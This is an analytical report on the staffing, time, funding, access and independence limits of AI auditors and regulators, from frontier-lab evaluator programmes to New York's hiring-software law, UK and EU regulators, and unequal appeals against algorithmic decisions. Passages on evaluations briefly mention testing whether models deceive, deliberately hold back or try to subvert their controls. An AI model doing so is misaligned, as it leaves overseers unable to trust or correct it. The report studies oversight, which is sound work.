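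Access to a model's internals would allow another check. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' political views. If she can't tell from the model's internal activity whether a user claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to that claim. She could search the activity for traces of her own identity in the same way. These methods are still imperfect, and they require more than query access.

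## Auditors' time, staff, money and independence

Even with the access they want, auditors need tests, computing power, people who understand the results and enough time to produce a finding. Someone also has to pay for the audit, and this is often the company being audited.

### From a question to a report

Suppose a developer lets an outside group test whether its new agent can break into a company's network without human help. The testing has five stages, and each is typically short of something different.

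| Stage | What the auditors do | What they tend to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Agree with the developer on the question, the version of the model and the access | Bargaining power |
| Building tests | Set up practice networks and have people break into them, to learn how hard they are | Experts, and months to prepare |
| Running tests | Let the agent attack each network several times | Computing budget, and days before the release |
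| Interpreting results | Work out whether the agent couldn't get in, gave up or held back | Skilled readers' time |
| Reporting | Write up the findings and argue over what the developer wants removed | Freedom to publish |

Extra money mostly helps auditors build, run and interpret tests. It does little to widen what an audit covers, because an auditor can't test a model that the developer left out of the agreement. For example, METR's first assessment under OpenAI's new evaluation programme covers one training run, OpenAI's largest to use reinforcement learning (training by reward), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

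Having enough money doesn't guarantee that an auditor can publish its findings either. Transluce, the lab that tested how Claude responds to different users, has agreed to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Under the terms set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models. If that model turns out to be the most deceptive, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will read the findings, but they won't be made public.

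### Weeks with the model

Outside evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. This difference is larger than it looks because some work takes the same time in either case. If auditors need three days to connect their tests to a new model and check that everything works, they have 17 days left for everything else in a 20-day window, but only two in a five-day window.

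Neither window is long enough to build many new tests, so evaluators have to use tests they designed for earlier models, which may be too easy for the new one.

Some evaluators now get much more time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them.

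| Assessment | Time |
|---|---|
| Outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release | about 1 week |
| Most evaluations under the EU Code of Practice | at least 20 business days |
| Transluce's review of OpenAI's internal tests, from December 2026 | 6 weeks |
| METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving | about 11 weeks |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | 4 months |

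The longer projects address broader questions, so they don't replace a test of each new model, but they can cover earlier stages of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it wants to do this kind of work, but the facts support it. Even a long testing period before release would have missed the internal model behind most of the attack, because the model never reached that stage.

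### Running out of hard tests

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its test suite take 16 hours or more, so when a model can do nearly all the shorter ones, METR can't tell how far its abilities extend. Even if the model solves all five, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be as low as 48%, the lower bound of a 95% confidence interval.

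The task lengths are uncertain too. METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and has to estimate the rest. To measure one, it must pay people to do the task. If three programmers each spend 16 hours on it at $100 an hour, that costs $4,800. A month-long task (160 hours) would cost $48,000, and the developer may have a better model by the time the programmers finish.

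Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a way to avoid this problem in mathematics. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed and nobody had solved by August 2026. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, so Epoch AI needs neither human completion times nor an answer key.

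Even these problems become less useful as tests once their solutions are online, because a later model may learn them in training. People or AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's running list (2026). Epoch AI can leave out problems whose solutions a model may have learned, but that would already reduce the test to 51 problems for a model trained on all 17 solutions.

Auditors can't use this approach for most dangerous abilities because they have no equivalent of Lean. For example, no program can confirm that a plan to manipulate voters would work.

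### How much a "no" costs

Epoch AI's test also shows how much a result can depend on the budget. Each model got one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt, so a full run costs at most $20,400 per model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and changes to the agent's setup. Astra solved three more problems, and the total computing cost rose to over $220,000, about 11 times that of the original run. Each successful attempt at these problems cost between $363 and $1,384, so a $300 limit would have stopped all of them. Luck also played a part, since Astra solved two of the three problems in only one of three attempts each.

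A spending limit is a fair way to compare models, but it can make a dangerous model look harmless. An agent that can't break into a network for $300 might still succeed for a criminal willing to spend $1,400. And if the agent succeeds in one attempt out of three, an auditor who tries once will miss this 67% of the time. She needs eight attempts to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. Eight attempts on each of 68 networks, at $600 an attempt, cost about $326,000. Someone also has to review all 544 attempts, which takes 272 hours at half an hour each.

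Auditors need to read failures especially carefully, because the score alone doesn't show why a model failed. A model that reaches the spending limit on this test may have had the right idea but failed to translate it into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, its proof ran to 18 pages, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code.

### Six people in a large company

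METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research is sending six to OpenAI. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because it can't audit a job that none of its members has done. If a developer had 20 kinds of specialist, from people who filter training data to people who protect the servers, six auditors who could each cover two of those jobs would leave at least eight unexamined.

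Chiodo's rule seems too strict for a narrow question. Apollo Research doesn't need an expert in every part of the business to learn whether models try to get around their controls. The rule makes more sense when auditors have to confirm that a whole company is safe or has slowed down, since the evidence could be in any department.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes a similar complaint in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He says large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, while six people at Anthropic will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that evaluators with too few resources may achieve little. AI tools can do some of the reading, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation, but people had to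 find the mistakes they made there.

Auditors have difficulty hiring more staff because developers want the same people. Part of the pay gap between auditors and developers comes from independence rules. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. This rule is sensible but expensive for a researcher who leaves Anthropic to evaluate it. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the company was preparing what could be the biggest stock market launch ever, and a nonprofit has no shares to offer in return.

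A developer can also try to buy an evaluator. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a news report that OpenAI considered paying over $5 billion for Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Goodfire reportedly declined, and it is now one of the four groups in OpenAI's evaluation programme.

Some evaluators are well funded. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. If a senior researcher costs $500,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure), that would pay for 142 such researchers for a year. But METR also has other expenses, such as security. In 2026, attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets will attract more attacks.

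### Who pays the auditor

Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, so METR's $71 million would cover about two months.

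*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks this is the wrong way to fund evaluators and would prefer pooled or government money, which doesn't yet exist for this purpose. Accenture is also the largest business user of Claude Code. It relies on the tool, so it has a reason to want faults found, but it may not want to publicise faults in something it has given to its own staff. Its size is an advantage, because a large firm can survive losing a client more easily than a small evaluator can.

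METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts access to models and free use of them. Transluce also takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, provides the devices and has to approve the staff. Under these arrangements, the developer pays no fee but can still stop the work. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. Experts who spoke to Reuters for *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

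Public funding would free evaluators from relying on clients and donors, but it wouldn't by itself get them more time with a model. The UK's publicly funded AI Security Institute had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests as much. Public money also depends on politics. In the US, President Trump has praised AI executives for policing themselves, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

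The source of the money therefore seems to matter less than who chooses the auditor and who can dismiss them. A company that pays for an audit but can't choose the auditor or cancel the audit has less influence over it than a company that gets a free audit on its own terms.

### Evaluators with a desk and a badge

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. They would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish what they found. Amodei wants the industry to improve its models more slowly, and outsiders need a way to check that companies keep a promise to do so. The other two steps in his plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, are coordination among companies in democratic countries and then an international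 effort that includes authoritarian governments.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". According to CNBC, Trump and most of the largest US technology companies also supported the idea.

Chiodo calls Amodei's view of what this requires "extremely naive". He expects auditors with a badge and a desk to join the staff for drinks on Fridays, befriend them and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also thinks that auditors need access to people more than to documents, which means they can't keep their distance entirely. Companies could admit new auditors every few months, much as bank supervisors rotate their examiners. This would leave less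 time for friendships to form, but it would take more auditors, and each new team would have to learn how the company works.

Amodei wants Anthropic to be able to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not findings that merely look bad. Both critics also object to this. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has already "lost the game", and Edwards expects political and business considerations to determine what companies remove.

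METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic gives both sides some support. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of how much the company's development had sped up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, so Edwards was right that business would play a part.

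METR was able to publish a finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up. This was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, especially so close to its stock market launch. Publishing the finding is some evidence against capture, but METR did the study separately from the new programme, so we can't tell from it how evaluators will behave after a year in that programme.

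Critics worry that OpenAI's evaluators will have too little access to the company. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. It also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, though it may tell the public if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

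OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks that role looks like contract work, and it seems closer to consulting than to auditing.

Employees may also be afraid to talk, so an evaluator who has permission to interview them can still learn little. In October, OpenAI fired three people, two of whom believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of those fired, Mikita Balesni, says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak up.

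### Are there enough auditors?

Illinois will soon require audits that developers have so far arranged voluntarily. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The law also covers what access auditors get and what developers must publish about the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Illinois partly modelled its law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but neither requires such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

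The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. At the hypothetical salary used above, six auditors cost $1 million for four months, so complying might cost a developer at least as much as a first fine. A developer that broke the law would still risk its reputation and the larger fines. The law also has the developer hire the auditor, so the auditor still has a reason to be tactful.

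California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors. A registry can help a company find an auditor, but it doesn't train new ones.

The companies that signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, including Anthropic and OpenAI, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of keeping that pledge. CNBC notes that nobody has settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access they will get or whom they will report to. A company could therefore meet the pledge with a very small audit.

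Whether there are enough auditors depends on how thorough an audit has to be. Suppose ten developers come under the Illinois law. If each needs six auditors for four months, the audits take 240 person-months a year, or 20 full-time auditors. If all the audits are due in the same four months, they need 60 auditors. The existing evaluators and a few large consulting firms could probably find that many by 2028. But if each developer needs 30 auditors all year, which would come closer to Chiodo's standard, the total is 300, many of them specialists whom developers are also trying to hire.

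The Illinois audits may be nearer the low end. An experienced auditor from another industry can check whether a developer published its safety framework and ran the tests it promised. Judging whether those tests were hard enough takes the same rare skills as building them. Many people with those skills learned them at the companies that now need auditing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". Such periods usually stop people from moving directly between a company and its auditor. They protect independence, but they also keep some of the best-qualified people from auditing while their knowledge is fresh.

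## Regulators' staff, budgets and powers

Auditors mostly see what a company agrees to show them. A regulator can often demand documents and punish a company that refuses, but it needs staff to do this, and it competes with auditors and developers for the same specialists.

### From a complaint to a fine

Suppose a company's hiring software unlawfully marks down certain applicants. Someone has to notice the problem. A city agency then has to get the scores and records from the company, work out what the software does, decide on a penalty and defend it if the company goes to court.

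These stages compete for the same people. If the agency has ten investigators who each work 200 days a year, it has 2,000 working days. A hundred complaints at 15 days each take up 1,500, and two court appeals at 250 days each take up the rest. That leaves no time to check companies no one has complained about. If one investigator leaves, the agency has to drop about 13 complaints or settle an appeal it might have won. A better complaints website wouldn't help, because it would send more cases to the same investigators.

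An agency that relies on complaints finds only the problems that people report. Rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, so unfair hiring software may produce very few complaints. A budget office could then conclude from the low number of complaints that the agency has enough staff.

### New York City's hiring law

Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 depends on complaints. Since July 2023, the city has enforced the law's ban on using automated tools to screen job candidates unless the employer has had the tool audited for bias and told candidates about it, according to the *DCWP AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Each year, an independent auditor must compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation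 per day. The law doesn't require the tool to pass the audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

It also covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. A tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each company decides for itself whether its use of a tool is covered.

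For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The study can't establish how many of the other 373 employers (95%), for which the students found no audit report, broke the law. Some may not use the kind of tool the law covers, or may have decided that theirs isn't covered. Others may have hidden the report deep in their website, or commissioned an audit and not published it. The paper calls this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

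In nearly all the published audits, the less-selected group was selected at least 80% as often as the most-selected one, which meets the usual rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may not have published them. A single violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, so an employer with a bad audit could save money by illegally withholding it.

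### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective". His auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

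The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. If all 17 are real and include the one the department found, it caught about 6% of them. The department relied on lists by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union to find the companies. All 32 had published audits, so it was checking employers that had at least tried to comply.

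Money explains only part of this. The department could have used its workbook for investigating such cases and asked the city's technology office for help, but it did neither. Sources also disagree about its powers. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempts it.

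The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, since a department that barely looks will find little evidence. The second is more convincing. Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani's Regulatory War on Delivery Apps Under Threat Amid Budget Crunch* (2026) reports that the mayor's preliminary budget for 2027 cut the department's funding from $81.7 million to $74.7 million, and that a complaint already took six months to become an investigation. The same staff must soon enforce new protections for delivery workers, and the preliminary budget included no money for a website where those workers could complain. These sums cover all of the department's work, so they don't show how much it spends on overseeing hiring software.

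The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better routing of complaints and more use of the technology office. It refused to study why it gets so few complaints or to set up ways of finding violations that nobody reports.

### Money and powers in the UK

The UK has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI but none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Three of these regulators described their work to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and Lords, in February 2026. The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), shows that they lack different things.

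The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) lacks money. Its budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed for its legal duties. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, described this as a 35% cut, which must mean in real terms, since the cash amount hasn't changed. On her figure, the EHRC would now need about £26 million (17.1 ÷ 0.65) to buy what £17.1 million once did, and it has since taken on new duties, such as gender pay gap reporting. When the committee asked about bias in AI, she said the issue was less powers than capacity. The EHRC can demand the data behind a system that seems to discriminate, but it also needs people to analyse that data.

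The EHRC supported a case brought by an Uber Eats driver who couldn't log on to work because facial recognition software didn't recognise him. Stephenson said the driver couldn't have afforded to go to court without its support. With a frozen budget, the EHRC can do this for only a few people.

Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety, is better staffed, with around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. It estimates that it regulates about 150,000 online services, or 2,500 for each AI specialist, though most of these services probably never need a specialist's attention. Ofcom is limited more by its remit than by its staffing. Some AI chatbots don't fit the types of service that the Online Safety Act covers, and Ofcom can't act on harmful but legal content unless it harms children.

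The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, is getting new powers to compel witnesses and to require technical reports that a third party writes and the company pays for. This moves much of the cost of analysis from the regulator to the company. The ICO still has to choose which companies to ask, and it needs staff who can recognise a poor report.

None of the three can stop a company from releasing an AI product. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended changing that. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for a new law, with heavier duties for riskier systems, and a single AI regulator to enforce it. At present, developers deal with the UK's AI Security Institute voluntarily, and the institute has no legal powers. The government's reply was due by 14 November.

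### Thirty-six people in Brussels

The European Commission has powers that the UK committee wants a regulator to have, at least over general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from developers, test their models, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also interview a company's staff and bar its products from the EU market, and has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Whistleblowers could be especially useful because people outside a developer can't complain about a model they have never seen.

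The EU AI Office has 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). AP reports that the office is adding 38 people to monitor companies. The two figures are close enough that they may describe the same team; if not, they total only 74. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The office as a whole has about 145 staff, and its fixed pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for recruits, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

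Whether 36 people are too few depends on what they try to do. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for a four-month evaluation. At that rate, 36 people could complete 18 evaluations a year. This might cover the handful of developers with the most capable models, but it would leave nobody to read other companies' documents, follow up tips or prepare for court.

In late August, the AI Office sent its first requests for information, asking some developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It also wrote to over 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed summary of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports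 that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, companies don't have to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine them for a misleading reply. If the same applies to these letters about models, companies can decline to answer them.

A letter asking a company for information takes the office little work, because the company has to prepare the answer. Checking the answer is harder. A summary of training data may look complete, and the office would need to test the model or hear from an employee to learn what the company left out.

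The Commission plans to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers, an official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Researchers and campaign groups have urged it to use its powers early, because the first few months will affect what companies expect for years. Dialogue suits a small team, since a developer that agrees to change something won't appeal. But developers have less reason to agree if they think the Commission will never fine them. The Commission also has to consider the US government, as President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes that the Commission faces criticism within the EU too, over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

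National authorities enforce the EU's rules for most other AI systems, including hiring software, so more staff in Brussels would do little for the rejected job applicant. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because countries were late in setting up these authorities. A government can also name an authority without giving it any specialists, so applicants' chances of having their rights enforced could vary widely between EU countries, even though the rights are the same.

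### What financial regulators don't know

A regulator that doesn't know which companies use AI can hardly choose which ones to inspect. Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reported that only 24% of financial authorities collect data on how the industry uses AI, and that 43% have no plans to start within two years. The survey behind these figures is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which covered 130 central banks and other financial regulators. About 31 of them therefore collect such data, and about 56 don't intend to start soon. (The survey also found that 24% of regulators use no foundation models themselves, which is a separate result.)

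The other 76% may still know something about how banks use AI, because a bank supervisor can learn about a lending model during an ordinary inspection without keeping statistics on AI. But inspections cover one bank at a time, and finding out whether most banks rely on the same AI company requires comparable data from all of them. Of the regulators surveyed, 43% named dependence on a few suppliers as a concern.

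The survey also found that 40% of financial firms but 20% of regulators were at an advanced stage of using AI. Regulators named a lack of training (48%), talent (47%) and technology (45%) among the main obstacles. A regulator may be able to oversee AI without using much of it, but one that can't hire people to run a model will probably also have trouble hiring people to examine one. S&P Global adds that supervisors generally lack the detailed, real-time data that financial companies use.

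### Auditing the government's own AI

US government agencies increasingly use AI themselves, and that use also needs oversight. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) cites a federal inventory of 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of which agencies class as high-impact. Over the same period, the government ordered large cuts to its workforce and told agencies to adopt AI faster.

The Supreme Court has also made the later stages of enforcement harder. In 2024, it ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and it ruled that agencies can't use in-house judges to impose certain civil penalties. An agency may now have to persuade a judge and jury before it can fine a company, so it would probably finish fewer cases with the same number of lawyers.

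State and local governments have trouble even listing their AI systems. The New York Comptroller examined four state agencies in 2025 and found no inventory of their AI and little staff training, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*. New York City keeps a list but relies on its agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesman pointed out that the latest list had a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies are reporting more honestly or just that they are using more AI.

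Caputo proposes three changes to how courts and the public check government AI. Consider a benefits office whose software matches a claimant to another person's pay records:

- A "Model and System Dossier" would record the software's purpose, versions, tests and monitoring. The claimant's lawyer could look up whether the office had ever tested the matching.
- A "material-model-change trigger" would specify when an update changes the software so much that it amounts to a new rule. The office would then have to go through the legal process for changing a rule.
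- Under "deference to audit", judges would give more weight to an agency's decisions if it had audited its software against set standards for quality, fairness and accuracy.

The third proposal gives agencies a reason to pay for audits. It could also save work, because one audit of the matching software applies to thousands of claims. Caputo is wary of adding more procedure for its own sake. He mentions that changing one number in the US limit on fine particles in the air took three years and required processing 700,000 comments.

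Deferring to an audit makes sense only if someone can recognise a bad one. New York's consumer department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and missed most of the potential problems, and a judge has less time and usually no technical staff. Caputo hopes that AI tools will help courts and Congress question long technical records cheaply, but accepts that the tools would need testing for each field. An agency that has just lost its experts would also struggle to write a good dossier.

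### More money, one regulator or fewer duties

Stephenson thinks the UK government should first give its existing regulators enough money to do their jobs and coordinate with each other. These regulators already know their fields, and the laws against discrimination apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. Ofcom would accept a coordinating body as long as it left specialist questions to the regulators that know the subject. But more money alone wouldn't let any of them test a model before its release, and an agency may not use the help it already has, as happened with New York's department.

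Supporters of a single regulator compare AI to medicines. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, said nobody would dream of having no medicines regulator just because other bodies deal with privacy and human rights. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, reply that a central body could lack the specialist knowledge to understand how each industry uses AI. Both arguments are good, but they concern different jobs. One body could test each new model on behalf of all 13 regulators, so they wouldn't each have to try to hire people who can do it. Deciding whether an employer used the model unfairly requires knowledge of employment law, so the equality regulator should probably keep that job.

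Others would rather not add duties. The ICO told the committee that the challenges AI poses to privacy weren't "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Ludlam and colleagues mention fears in the technology sector that too much regulation would hold back innovation. Local Law 144 is another argument for fewer duties, because an unenforced rule mainly burdens those who obey it. The 18 employers who published audits paid for them and may have given evidence to people who want to sue, while an employer who ignored the law risked very little.

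However, removing a duty doesn't make the software any fairer. It closes the gap only on paper, as the insurer could by declaring that two minutes per claim is enough. A city with few investigators could instead make the duty easier to enforce by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. If the city published all the filings in one register, a clerk could identify the employers that had filed nothing in an afternoon. Some employers would file false statements, but the department would then have a specific claim to check.

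## How unequal capacity decides whose errors are corrected

When a regulator acts mainly on complaints, as New York City's consumer department does with hiring software, the people who complain influence what gets fixed for everyone. Individual appeals are the simplest case. For any group of people,

corrected errors = wrongful decisions × appeal rate × success rate

where the appeal rate is the share of wrongful decisions that people appeal. Suppose a benefits office's software wrongly refuses 1,000 people in each of two groups. Both groups win 80% of their appeals, but one appeals 30% of the time and the other 5%.

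| | Group that appeals often | Group that rarely appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 240 | 40 |
| Left standing | 760 | 960 |

The first group gets six times as many corrections, although the software made equally many mistakes about both groups and the appeals staff treated everyone alike. An inspector who compared overturn rates would see 80% for both groups and find nothing wrong. The first group also accounts for 86% of the successful appeals (240 of 280), so a manager who reads only those files might think the software makes most of its mistakes about people in that group.

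Fairer hearings wouldn't close the gap, because even if every appeal succeeded, the office would correct 300 errors in one group and 50 in the other. The gap also grows if the software makes more mistakes about the group that rarely appeals. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that such a group has to seek corrections more often, even if each case takes the same effort. If an appeal takes ten hours, a group with 2,000 wrongful refusals would need 20,000 hours to contest them all, twice as many as a group with 1,000.

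People may save their appeals for their strongest cases, which is consistent with the Medicare figures. In *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), a laboratory experiment on school places, participants took the quality of each claim into account. But a higher success rate can't make up for a 5% appeal rate.

### Who appeals in Cook County

Property tax is a good test of this because sale prices show roughly what each home is worth. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studies Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county assessor estimates the value of every home, and owners pay tax in proportion to that estimate. For years the county overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid a larger share of their home's actual value in tax.

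In 2021, the assessor's office started using a machine-learning model in Chicago, with much more detailed data on location. Liu estimates that the change removed about half of the distortion. The assessment of a $200,000 home fell by about 19% relative to that of a $543,000 home, which is equivalent to roughly $660 a year in tax. The study covers 176,567 sales, but the size of the effect is less certain than that number implies because the county reassesses homes in only three large areas, which leaves few comparisons.

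Owners can appeal to the Assessor's Office and then to the Board of Review, whose value determines the tax bill. If owners of expensive homes were much better at this, they could win back what the new model had taken from them. Liu's appendix on appeals covers 3.7 million yearly assessments from 2021 to 2024:

| | Average | Difference for a home assessed at $543,000 instead of $200,000 | Difference for an entirely Black and Hispanic neighbourhood instead of one with no such residents |
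|---|---|---|---|
| Owner appealed | 13% | +6.5 points | −5.4 points |
| Appellant had a professional agent | 62% | no clear difference | −12 points |
| Appellant got a lower value | 50% | +23 points | +8 points |
| Average reduction for appellants | 4.6% | +3 points | +2 points |

Owners of more expensive homes appealed more often, won more often and got larger reductions. Owners in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods appealed less and were less likely to have help, but they did somewhat better when they appealed. Liu thinks these owners may appeal mainly when the overvaluation is obvious.

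*The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2021) used earlier Cook County records and found that minority homeowners were less likely to appeal, less likely to win and typically got smaller reductions when they won. Liu got a different result, but looked at the neighbourhood rather than the race of the owner, so both results could be right.

People may appeal less often because they have less to gain, rather than because they are less able to appeal. At Chicago's tax rate of 1.69%, a 5% reduction saves the owner of a $543,000 home about $459 a year and the owner of a $200,000 home about $169. *My Taxes are Too Darn High* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2020) found that both the expected savings and the trouble of filing affect whether households appeal. Some owners of cheap homes may sensibly decide that $169 isn't worth an afternoon of paperwork, though others may need the money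 and not know how to appeal.

### Why appeals didn't undo the reform

Even so, appeals hardly changed the reform's effect. Liu's measure of it, from which the 19% comes, was 0.216 before any appeals, 0.219 after appeals to the assessor and 0.216 after appeals to the Board of Review.

Appeals changed assessments too little to matter much here. Counting owners who never appealed, appeals lowered the $543,000 home's assessment by about 0.9 percentage points more than the other home's. This is less than a twentieth of the 19% by which the reform had shifted the two assessments relative to each other. Most owners didn't appeal, half of those who did got nothing, and the typical reduction was modest.

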